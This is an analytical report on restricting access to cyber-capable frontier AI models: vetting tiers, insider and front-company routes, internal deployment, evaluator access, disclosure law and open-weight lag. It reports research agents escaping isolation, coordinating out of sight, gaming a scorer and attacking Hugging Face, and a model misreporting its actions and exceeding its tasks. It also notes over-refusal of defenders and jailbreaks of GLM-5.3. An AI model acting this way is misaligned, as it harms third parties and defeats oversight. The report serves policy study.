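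Contractors pose a particular problem because they may have a customer's access without being fully under its control. If the account in *Closing the AI Security Gap* is right, the outsiders who reached Mythos Preview in April used a contractor's access. Anthropic now tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply for its own access. In the two higher tiers, a customer may add only members of the team named in its application. These rules make it harder to lend access innocently, but a careless customer could still share a session or pass on the model's answers.

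The login rules deal with stolen credentials. An API key is a string of characters that works like a password for a program, and anyone who copies it can use it. Under Anthropic's seven-day limit, a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December, Anthropic also bars static and long-lived keys from Defense Access, and recommends a system in which a program proves its identity to get short-lived credentials. Phishing-resistant logins stop attackers from collecting a password through a fake website and reusing it. OpenAI's list of approved network addresses makes a stolen key useless from any other address.

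These rules help much less if an attacker takes control of an approved employee's computer. The requests then come from the right device and network after a genuine login. A developer would have to notice that the requests themselves looked suspicious, for example if an employee who normally reviewed code started asking for attacks on another company's servers.

### Front companies and recruited employees

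A state could apply through a company it controls. An organisation applying for Defense Access provides its legal name, address and registration number, identifies the person applying and describes its security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. This process is probably enough to stop someone who has made up a company, but an intelligence agency can register a real one and staff it. The agency can also have genuine passports issued to its officers under false names, so even a careful check of a passport might find nothing wrong.

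Red Team Access has stricter requirements. A small testing firm without one of the recognised accreditations must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its services, at least two testers with professional certificates, and proof of recent work such as a client reference. Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval to a firm that meets these conditions. A state in RAND's SL4 class could still meet them, since it can spend a year and up to $10 million on one operation. It could also buy a firm that already qualifies.

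One accepted form of evidence might be easier for a state to obtain than for an honest newcomer. A security firm can support its application with a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, which names whoever reports them. A state that holds several unreported flaws could reveal one of the less useful ones and have its front company take the credit.

Specialized Access is the hardest tier for a front company to enter, because the US government may know about connections that a commercial check would miss. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that for all tiers the company considers whether an organisation could divert the capability to others, and whether someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria could exclude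 many fronts, though a careful state would set up its company in a friendly country with ordinary commercial clients.

Recruiting an employee avoids most of these problems. For example, a foreign agency could recruit an engineer whose job is to find flaws in his company's web browser and show that an attacker could use them. The agency would pay him to pass on one exploit before the company fixed the flaw. The company is genuine, he has passed its background check, and he routinely asks for browser exploits, so nothing in the request would distinguish it from the hundreds he makes honestly.

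His employer's permission doesn't help much either, because an exploit that works on his copy of the browser also works on everyone else's. Anthropic allows approved customers to study software independently and report what they find to its maker, so a front company could report some flaws and give others to the state.

A developer could look for this by comparing the flaws its model finds with those its customers later report. Researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so the developer would need to keep records of its model's findings longer than Anthropic's default of 30 days. OpenAI has added other monitoring to GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. More frequent checks should catch an intruder who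 makes unusual requests, but they give OpenAI little reason to suspect the browser engineer.

A state that gets into one of these programmes has some reason to be careful, because a mistake could make it lose the account, the front company and the people involved. It would still gain more than a user of the limited public version. The case for vetted access therefore depends on defenders gaining enough to outweigh occasional leaks to the most capable adversaries.

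### Are the tiers too narrow for defenders?

Defenders complain that the models in these programmes still refuse too many requests. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across frontier models. In November, some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, according to The Vanguard USA. Blue customers still get refusals that attackers can avoid by using open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

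The complaint is strongest for independent researchers. They cannot apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access, however skilled they are, and Anthropic says its safeguards may block permitted work for customers in every tier. A criminal can use an open-weight model without applying to anyone. That model is weaker than Astra, though, and a defender may lose less when Astra refuses a request than by using a weaker model for everything. But for exploit work, a weaker model that always answers can be more useful than a stronger one that stops halfway.

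Developers could reply that individuals are harder to check and have no employer to supervise them. That justifies caution about helping them write exploits, but it is weak grounds for refusing someone with a long public record of reporting security flaws, which is better evidence of good intentions than a company registration. An access tier for such individuals would probably add little risk compared with the help it gave.

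Vetting can also take too long. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but in December it said Red Team applications were taking longer because of high demand. An organisation that first applies while under attack, as Hugging Face was in July, may get permission too late. Likely targets should therefore apply before an emergency, and developers could offer a faster route for organisations that can show they are under attack.

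### Who chooses the defenders?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models now gives cybersecurity companies a competitive advantage, as talent, data and infrastructure do. Anthropic's first partners in Glasswing included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. Rivals outside the programme had to compete without the model, and their customers may have been less well protected as a result.

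The companies give themselves wide discretion over access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" as one consideration, which could favour a large vendor over a town council that only wants to protect itself. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days, but Anthropic doesn't describe an appeal to anyone outside the company.

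*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that regulating bodies, rather than developers, should run tiers of access. Small models for education would be open to everyone, and more capable models for research would require users to identify themselves. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and only for approved purposes. An independent body would publish the criteria and required evidence for each tier.

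An outside body would have less commercial interest in the decisions than the developer does, and applicants would know what to prove. It might also be slow. Toh and Jain acknowledge that rules set by law are "authoritative but slow and coarse", so they prefer an independent evaluator to fixed thresholds in legislation. But an independent evaluator would need the developer's records to see who was misusing a model, and it would have to act within hours if an attacker took over an account. It would be sensible to let the developer suspend accounts at once and have the outside body set the criteria and hear appeals.

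Government involvement also creates problems. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, which affected companies with multinational security teams. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that a blunt restriction could slow repairs and "push workarounds into less transparent channels". If a government chose who gets access instead of companies, the choice might be biased by nationality rather than commercial interest.

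### Smaller and foreign organisations

Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American organisations. A practical reason for this was that fixing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who installs the update. A small utility in another country benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, but it doesn't get the same protection if the weakness is in its own configuration or in local software that none of the partners uses.

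Anthropic has since widened the programme. The June expansion reached organisations in more than 15 countries, and the October tiers let any organisation or individual on a paid plan apply for at least Defense Access. But foreign customers are less certain of getting access. After the government lifted its export controls, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. A developer may also refuse a foreign applicant because of its country's laws, for fear that the government there could force the applicant to share its access. Such refusals are hard to avoid, but they can leave honest hospitals and power companies without the tool.

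Small organisations may not have anyone who can use a powerful security model, or the money to meet the login and device rules. Giving them an account would give attackers another weakly protected way to reach the model, without helping the organisation much. A specialist who uses the model for them may help more.

Both companies allow this under separate approvals. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, an approved firm's staff use Claude on the customer's systems and hand over only a finished report or repaired code. The customer never sends the model a request. Anthropic also accepts products that use the model in the background for defensive work, as long as customers can't see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers give the model their own instructions. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme that lets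 approved companies build OpenAI's cyber models into security products and managed services.

Such a service can protect hundreds of small organisations while only a few trained people use the model. But the firm must check that customers own the systems they want tested, or a criminal could hire it to find a victim's weaknesses. The firm also becomes a more valuable target, because an intruder could see unrepaired flaws in many customers' systems. And a managed service may cost more than a small hospital can afford, although Anthropic's $35 million in credits for open-source security and OpenAI's planned $1 billion initiative for defenders of critical infrastructure will help some organisations.

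### The cost of keeping records

Developers need records of what approved customers ask the model to do so that they can discover misuse. By default, Anthropic requires that people be able to review the requests that its automated systems flag. These records are unusually sensitive in security work because they may contain a customer's private code and a list of weaknesses the customer hasn't yet fixed, sometimes with instructions for exploiting them.

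Storing logs of many customers' security flaws in one place creates a target. A state that broke into the developer could steal the logs even if it never obtained the weights. A developer that wants defenders to trust it with this information therefore has to protect its logs almost as carefully as its model.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which monitors exchanges within the customer's own storage, is a partial solution. It was not yet generally available in early December. Until it is, some customers with an existing exemption can use the programme without leaving their data with Anthropic. OpenAI lets Daybreak customers opt out of having their data used to train its models, but this protects against a different risk, because a company can still store data that it doesn't train on.

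Letting customers store their own records reduces the harm from a breach at the developer, but it could make a dishonest customer harder to investigate. A front company would have a strong reason to choose this option, because it could delete or withhold records that would expose it. The developer would then have to rely on its automated monitoring to have caught the problem at the time. Exemptions are easier to justify for a bank or hospital with a long history than for a new testing firm with permission to write exploits.

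## Is it safer to keep the model inside the company?

A developer that cannot tell good customers from bad ones could let only its own staff and systems use a model. Outsiders then couldn't get an exploit by opening an account, and the weights would be somewhat easier to guard. But a model can also do harm from inside the company. In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out much of the attack on Hugging Face.

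Internal-only deployment makes sense for a few weeks or months while a developer tests a model and builds safeguards. It is much harder to defend as a lasting arrangement, because the developer then has a powerful tool that hardly anyone else can examine.

### Which channels it closes

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment largely closes two of the three access channels. A criminal or a foreign agency cannot use the model through an account without recruiting an employee or taking over an employee's login. A rival cannot distil the model by buying its answers, even through resellers or fraudulent accounts. An employee could still smuggle answers out, and it might not take many. About 5,000 short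 answers, roughly the number of chemicals covered in most of the chemistry experiments, would take up only 20 megabytes.

Keeping the model inside the company doesn't prevent theft, and may increase the motive for it. A state that could have bought access, or set up a front company to get it, now has to steal the weights or do without the model. The developer also still faces risks from its own staff, and from harmful actions the model takes without being asked.

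### Why the weights are easier to guard

A model for internal use can run on one group of machines, and only the people who maintain those machines need access to the weights. Fable, by contrast, runs in the data centres of several cloud companies.

The developer of an internal model can also close more network routes. RAND made an exception to SL5's network isolation for serving customers. An internal model doesn't need that exception, and its developer may be able to cut it off from the internet altogether. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had done this before it resumed training its most capable models.

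Stolen weights are also harder to hide in an internal model's traffic than among the answers of a popular service. If 2,000 employees each get 500 answers a day, at four kilobytes an answer, the total is four gigabytes a day. A thief who replaced every answer with a disguised piece of a two-terabyte model would need 500 days to copy it all out. AI agents that work around the clock produce far more text, but most of it can stay on the company's own network.

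In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that giving outside evaluators deeper access to a model creates more opportunities to tamper with it, reverse-engineer it or steal its weights, unless the developer adds protections.

A developer can also withdraw an internal model without cutting off any customers. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. By 23 July, according to OpenAI, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved and had locked down the weights. The company later moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. But it had missed one little-used version, which it found and shut down on 29 July. Researchers save many versions of a model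 as they train it, so a research model may exist in more copies than its developer can easily track.

### Employees with fewer restrictions

Employees often work with a less restricted model than any customer gets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that frontier companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Some staff can also change the model's standing instructions or connect it to other tools. The model itself may have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs.

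A dishonest employee could therefore get help that even Anthropic's highest tier of vetted customers would not get. The employee is easier to identify than a customer, and the company can check his background and watch his work. But the risk also depends on how many people have access. The example of vetted customers used an invented 1 in 10,000 chance per year that each person lets an outsider in. With the same figure for employees, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 18% if 2,000 people have access and 1% if 100 do.

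Keeping a model inside the company is not enough if everyone there can use it. Stix and colleagues recommend several levels of internal access, based on what each person needs for their job and possibly on a security clearance.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The usual safeguards were off, so OpenAI relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

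The isolation failed. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what happened next. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

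Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them were working on tasks that had no solution because of a mistake in the test. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI says they were trying to find the solutions online, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting round restrictions, which can make a model more likely to do so again.

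OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents had begun leaving one another messages in May. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' activity, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff shut down an internal system after discovering that agents had taken control of it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's account that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

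Keeping the model from customers did not protect Hugging Face from the attack. Planning to sell it would not have prevented the attack either, because a developer also has to test a future product with its safeguards off.

The versions customers use may even be safer in this respect. After the attack, OpenAI found that running models with ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce how often they compromised computer systems by a factor of more than 100. A model that only staff use doesn't get these protections unless the developer adds them.

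Other companies face the same problem. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It judged that they plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make such deployments very hard to stop, but expected their ability to do so to grow substantially within months.

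### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it in late September because of how it behaved in tests, not because customers might misuse it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

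An improvement in the model's persistence may have been part of the cause. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to ease off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also rarely given up.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers from these faults, since they would have given it access to their files and accounts. It did less to protect OpenAI, which planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. A model that fails to meet that standard may still be available to staff, who can give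 it permissions that no customer could.

Another incident, on 20 September, shows why a developer also needs to restrict its own use of a model. An agent in training bypassed the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI says this was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came 11 days after the agents reached the internet. Detection was much faster in September, but an agent that can find new flaws could do a lot of damage in two and a half hours.

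OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped letting them use tools, until it had more precautions in place. It had already taken a smaller step in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused internal work on the first GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI says it also isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted saved versions and monitored everything the model did, including its reasoning. Before staff could use the model, it had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. These measures deal directly with harm from the model's own actions, and a developer needs them whether or not it has customers.

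### What outsiders lose

People outside the company learn a lot about a model once they can use it. Kwon and Casper list user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors as sources of information that are missing when a model is kept internal. For example, an outside group worked out why Fable 5 seemed to have become less intelligent, and researchers at Amazon found a weakness in its safeguards. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what the developer chooses to tell them about an internal model. Hugging Face discovered July's attack because it was the victim. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the public might not have heard about it.

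The AI forecaster Eli Lifland has pointed out that if a company delays public access to a model but keeps using it internally, the gap widens between what the company has and what everyone else can see. People would then have less warning of new abilities, less chance to examine them and less time to adapt. So if a model is too dangerous for the public, its developer should also ask whether it is too dangerous to use for AI research.

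Developers get a head start even with models they sell. OpenAI says its staff used GPT-6 Astra for weeks before the launch, and that its engineers used it to find and fix a cause of slow sessions in Codex. A head start of a few weeks is probably tolerable. The concern is that a developer might keep for itself a model that greatly speeds up AI research.

Stix and colleagues explain how that could lead to a "winner takes all" contest. AI researchers are among an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. A company whose model can do some of their work can use it to build a better model, which then does more of the work. Competitors that cannot buy either model fall further behind at each step. The company has a growing reason not to sell its models, because selling them would help competitors catch up.

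Suppose an internal model lets its developer do research one and a half times as fast as before. In a year, the developer would make as much progress as it used to make in 18 months, which would put it six months ahead of an otherwise equal rival still working at the old rate. The lead would be larger if each new model increased the speed again. If both companies could use the model, both would advance faster, but neither would gain on the other. The real effect may be smaller, because research also depends on chips and on experiments that take time to run.

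Stix and colleagues worry that a company could gain great economic and political power in this way without the public or the government noticing, and that this could eventually disrupt democratic institutions. This is the most speculative part of their argument, because it requires the company to have a large and lasting research advantage and to be able to use its power before others respond. But a government can't easily judge how likely this is if it doesn't know what the company's best model can do.

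But the argument about research doesn't clearly favour selling the model. Selling it speeds up everyone's research, including that of companies with weaker safeguards and states that want better weapons. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which anyone with a suitable subscription can use, is the first public model that OpenAI rates High for its ability to speed up AI development. People who mainly fear a single dominant company should welcome that release, but those more worried about rapid progress might prefer that neither the public nor OpenAI's researchers had the model.

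### Letting evaluators inside

A developer could answer part of the objection by showing an internal model to independent experts without giving the public access. The experts could also see things that customers never do, such as the model's full reasoning and how staff use it.

Outside evaluators have often had too little time and access for this. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many evaluators can send a model questions but cannot examine its internal workings, so they may miss a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The highest would let evaluators inspect and retrain the model, and give them comprehensive information about how the company built and tested it.

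Anthropic has since set up three tiers for its evaluators, according to the German technology site appdated:

- In the first tier, evaluators examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing a section on biological and chemical risks on these terms.
- In the second tier, they get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions. The evaluators may dispute those redactions publicly.
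- In the third tier, they have similar publishing rights and nearly the same access to systems as employees. Six METR staff have company computers, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to internal development systems.

Even METR's staff cannot see confidential customer data, legally protected business information or the model's architecture. Anthropic also decides which organisations to admit and which tier each one gets, so an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

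METR acknowledged this pressure in its report on the Hugging Face attack. Its investigators wrote that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced their drafting and editing judgements, though they stood by their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 of free credits to run its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets.

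The investigation was also narrow. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' work. Many records were so long that the researchers needed help reading them from AI agents, which were often unreliable. They didn't examine the agents' earlier behaviour in training or OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and says these investigations could take weeks or months. They would look at whether particular training had caused the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work.

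Admitting evaluators makes internal-only deployment slightly less secure, because each one is another person with access. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage this with temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and interfaces that let evaluators study a model without being able to copy it. Six carefully chosen people with company computers add much less risk than thousands of customers, but they also see much less of what the model can do because they can try far fewer uses.

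### What the law requires

Companies could stop admitting evaluators whenever they liked, so some governments have made disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act that December. In the European Union, a code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Kwon and Casper compared the main laws in January 2026.

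| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, explicitly, but key terms such as "extensively" have no definition | The same | Apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use; it exempts systems made solely for scientific research and development |
| Routine reporting | Quarterly summaries of internal use | The same | A detailed report when a model goes on the market; for internal systems, mainly a general safety framework |
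| Reporting of incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life |
| Protection for whistleblowers | For some employees | None | Not part of the comparison |

These duties give governments information they would otherwise lack, but they leave a lot to the companies. Under both state laws, regulators receive confidential summaries of the risks, not the test results behind them, and no independent party has to verify the summaries. Under the EU code, a developer must reassess a model when its abilities change "materially", but the developer decides what counts as material. The exemption for research may also matter, since the model behind the July attack was a research prototype.

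Quarterly reports are also slow compared with the problems they cover. About two months passed between the first messages among OpenAI's agents in May and the attack on Hugging Face in July. Incident reports are faster, but a company can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to realise that its own agents were probably responsible.

Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives, and with drug trials, where companies submit detailed plans before they begin. Stix and colleagues suggest something closer to that for AI. A developer would share a model's abilities, test results and safety measures with selected government agencies before its own staff began using the model. In return, the government might help it with security or energy supplies. If the arrangement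 were confidential, the government would learn about dangerous abilities without thieves being alerted to them, though the public would still have to trust both the government and the developer.

### Why companies rarely keep a model for long

A model that only employees use earns nothing from customers, and its developer has already paid to train it. In 2026, the best-known delays were short. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April but released Fable 5 about two months later. OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra on 7 August and began selling the model on 3 September. When it announced the pause, the company said it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved version 6.1.

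Commercial pressure was strong throughout. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors at that valuation expect sales to grow, and business customers who cannot get the best model from one company may move to the other.

In 2025, Stix and colleagues predicted that companies might sell less access to their best models as those models became more valuable for research. The releases of 2026 don't support this prediction so far, but that could change. Chips that answer customers' questions cannot run experiments at the same time. If an hour of a model's research became worth more to its developer than an hour of sales, the developer would have a financial reason to keep the model to itself.

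Companies never release some of their models. OpenAI never planned to sell the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, and companies have little reason to release versions that comply with any request. Developers face no pressure from lost revenue to release these models, and customers will never test them, so evaluators and disclosure laws matter most for these models.

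## How much time does restricting access buy?

Restricting access to a model probably gives defenders four to seven months to prepare for cyberattacks, which is roughly how long open-weight models took in 2026 to match the hacking ability of earlier closed models. Defenders with early access used the time to find thousands of serious flaws, but public records show far fewer repairs. The same delay would probably help less against biological weapons, because software updates can't protect people's bodies from them.

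### Why a restriction wears off

A developer can restrict access to its own model but can't control what other developers build. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, its programme for selected defenders, in June 2026, it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

Restricting access to a given level of ability loses most of its value when an open-weight model reaches that level. A rival that publishes its model's weights gives up the partial control over users that it would keep by selling access.

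Restricting access may also slow some rivals, because distillation helps them catch up. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones. Researchers estimate that the gap would be about 13 months if it depended only on computing power.

### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, researchers take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did at least as well on the same tests, and count the months between the two releases.

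The research organisation Epoch AI measures this lag with an index of general ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, but the lag varies by model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, was at least five months behind, since it scored 151.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's range for Kimi, 148 to 159, includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months before Kimi, and GPT-5.5, released three days after it.

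This kind of lag is measured in hindsight. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. But Claude Fable 5 was already well ahead of both, and the calculation doesn't predict how long an open-weight model would take to match it.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in the attack as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

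AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also warned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in ability it saw in April from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, is early evidence of how much time restricting access buys. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about four months behind leading American systems on cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it six to seven months behind.

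In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. This is a projection from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months, based on the argument that stricter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation could widen the gap. Donald Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks has also said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", but he was arguing that every month counts in a race, and 80,000 Hours, which quotes him, gives no measurement to support the figure.

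| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese models in general, projected | Up to 9 months |

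The estimates differ partly because they cover different models. Epoch's average uses whichever open-weight model was best at the time. In April, CAISI tested a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found it about eight months behind the US frontier in general ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse.

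Defenders would be wise to plan for the shorter estimates, since preparing too early usually costs less than preparing too late.

### Has GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos?

Anthropic says that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

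*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The test is also narrow. CAISI says it has 41 tasks, so each model presumably attempted each task ten times.

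Exploits can also be cheap to develop. In another of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about two known flaws and combined the flaws into an exploit. The work took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40.

Newer closed models are still ahead. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on a test of detecting flaws. The security research company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. In a separate assessment with somewhat different tests, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten.

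Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its case for restricting models is stronger if a rival's open-weight model is dangerous. But the other results also suggest that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits for single flaws, and that it is not close to newer models at carrying out whole attacks.

The first 50 or so Glasswing partners therefore had four to five months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 appeared. Organisations that joined in June had two or three months. Those that first got access through Anthropic's October tiers had no head start over attackers using GLM-5.3, though Mythos had improved by then.

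### What defenders did with the time

By Anthropic's count, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks of Glasswing. That count doesn't measure how many they repaired.

Some partners repaired flaws quickly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla controls Firefox's code, has a security team and sends out updates itself.

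Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on a few volunteer maintainers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. A serious flaw took about two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws, which listed 37,966 findings on 2 November. Anthropic had marked 217 of them, or about 0.6%, as fixed. Since early September, it had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

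VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, calls this a "staggering failure". The figures probably make the programme look worse than it was. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, and VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The ledger also covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products. But even five times as many open-source fixes as the ledger lists would be less than 3% of the findings.

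Some findings also don't need fixing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings it has checked are real. Curl is only one project, but its experience is a reason not to count every finding as a danger.

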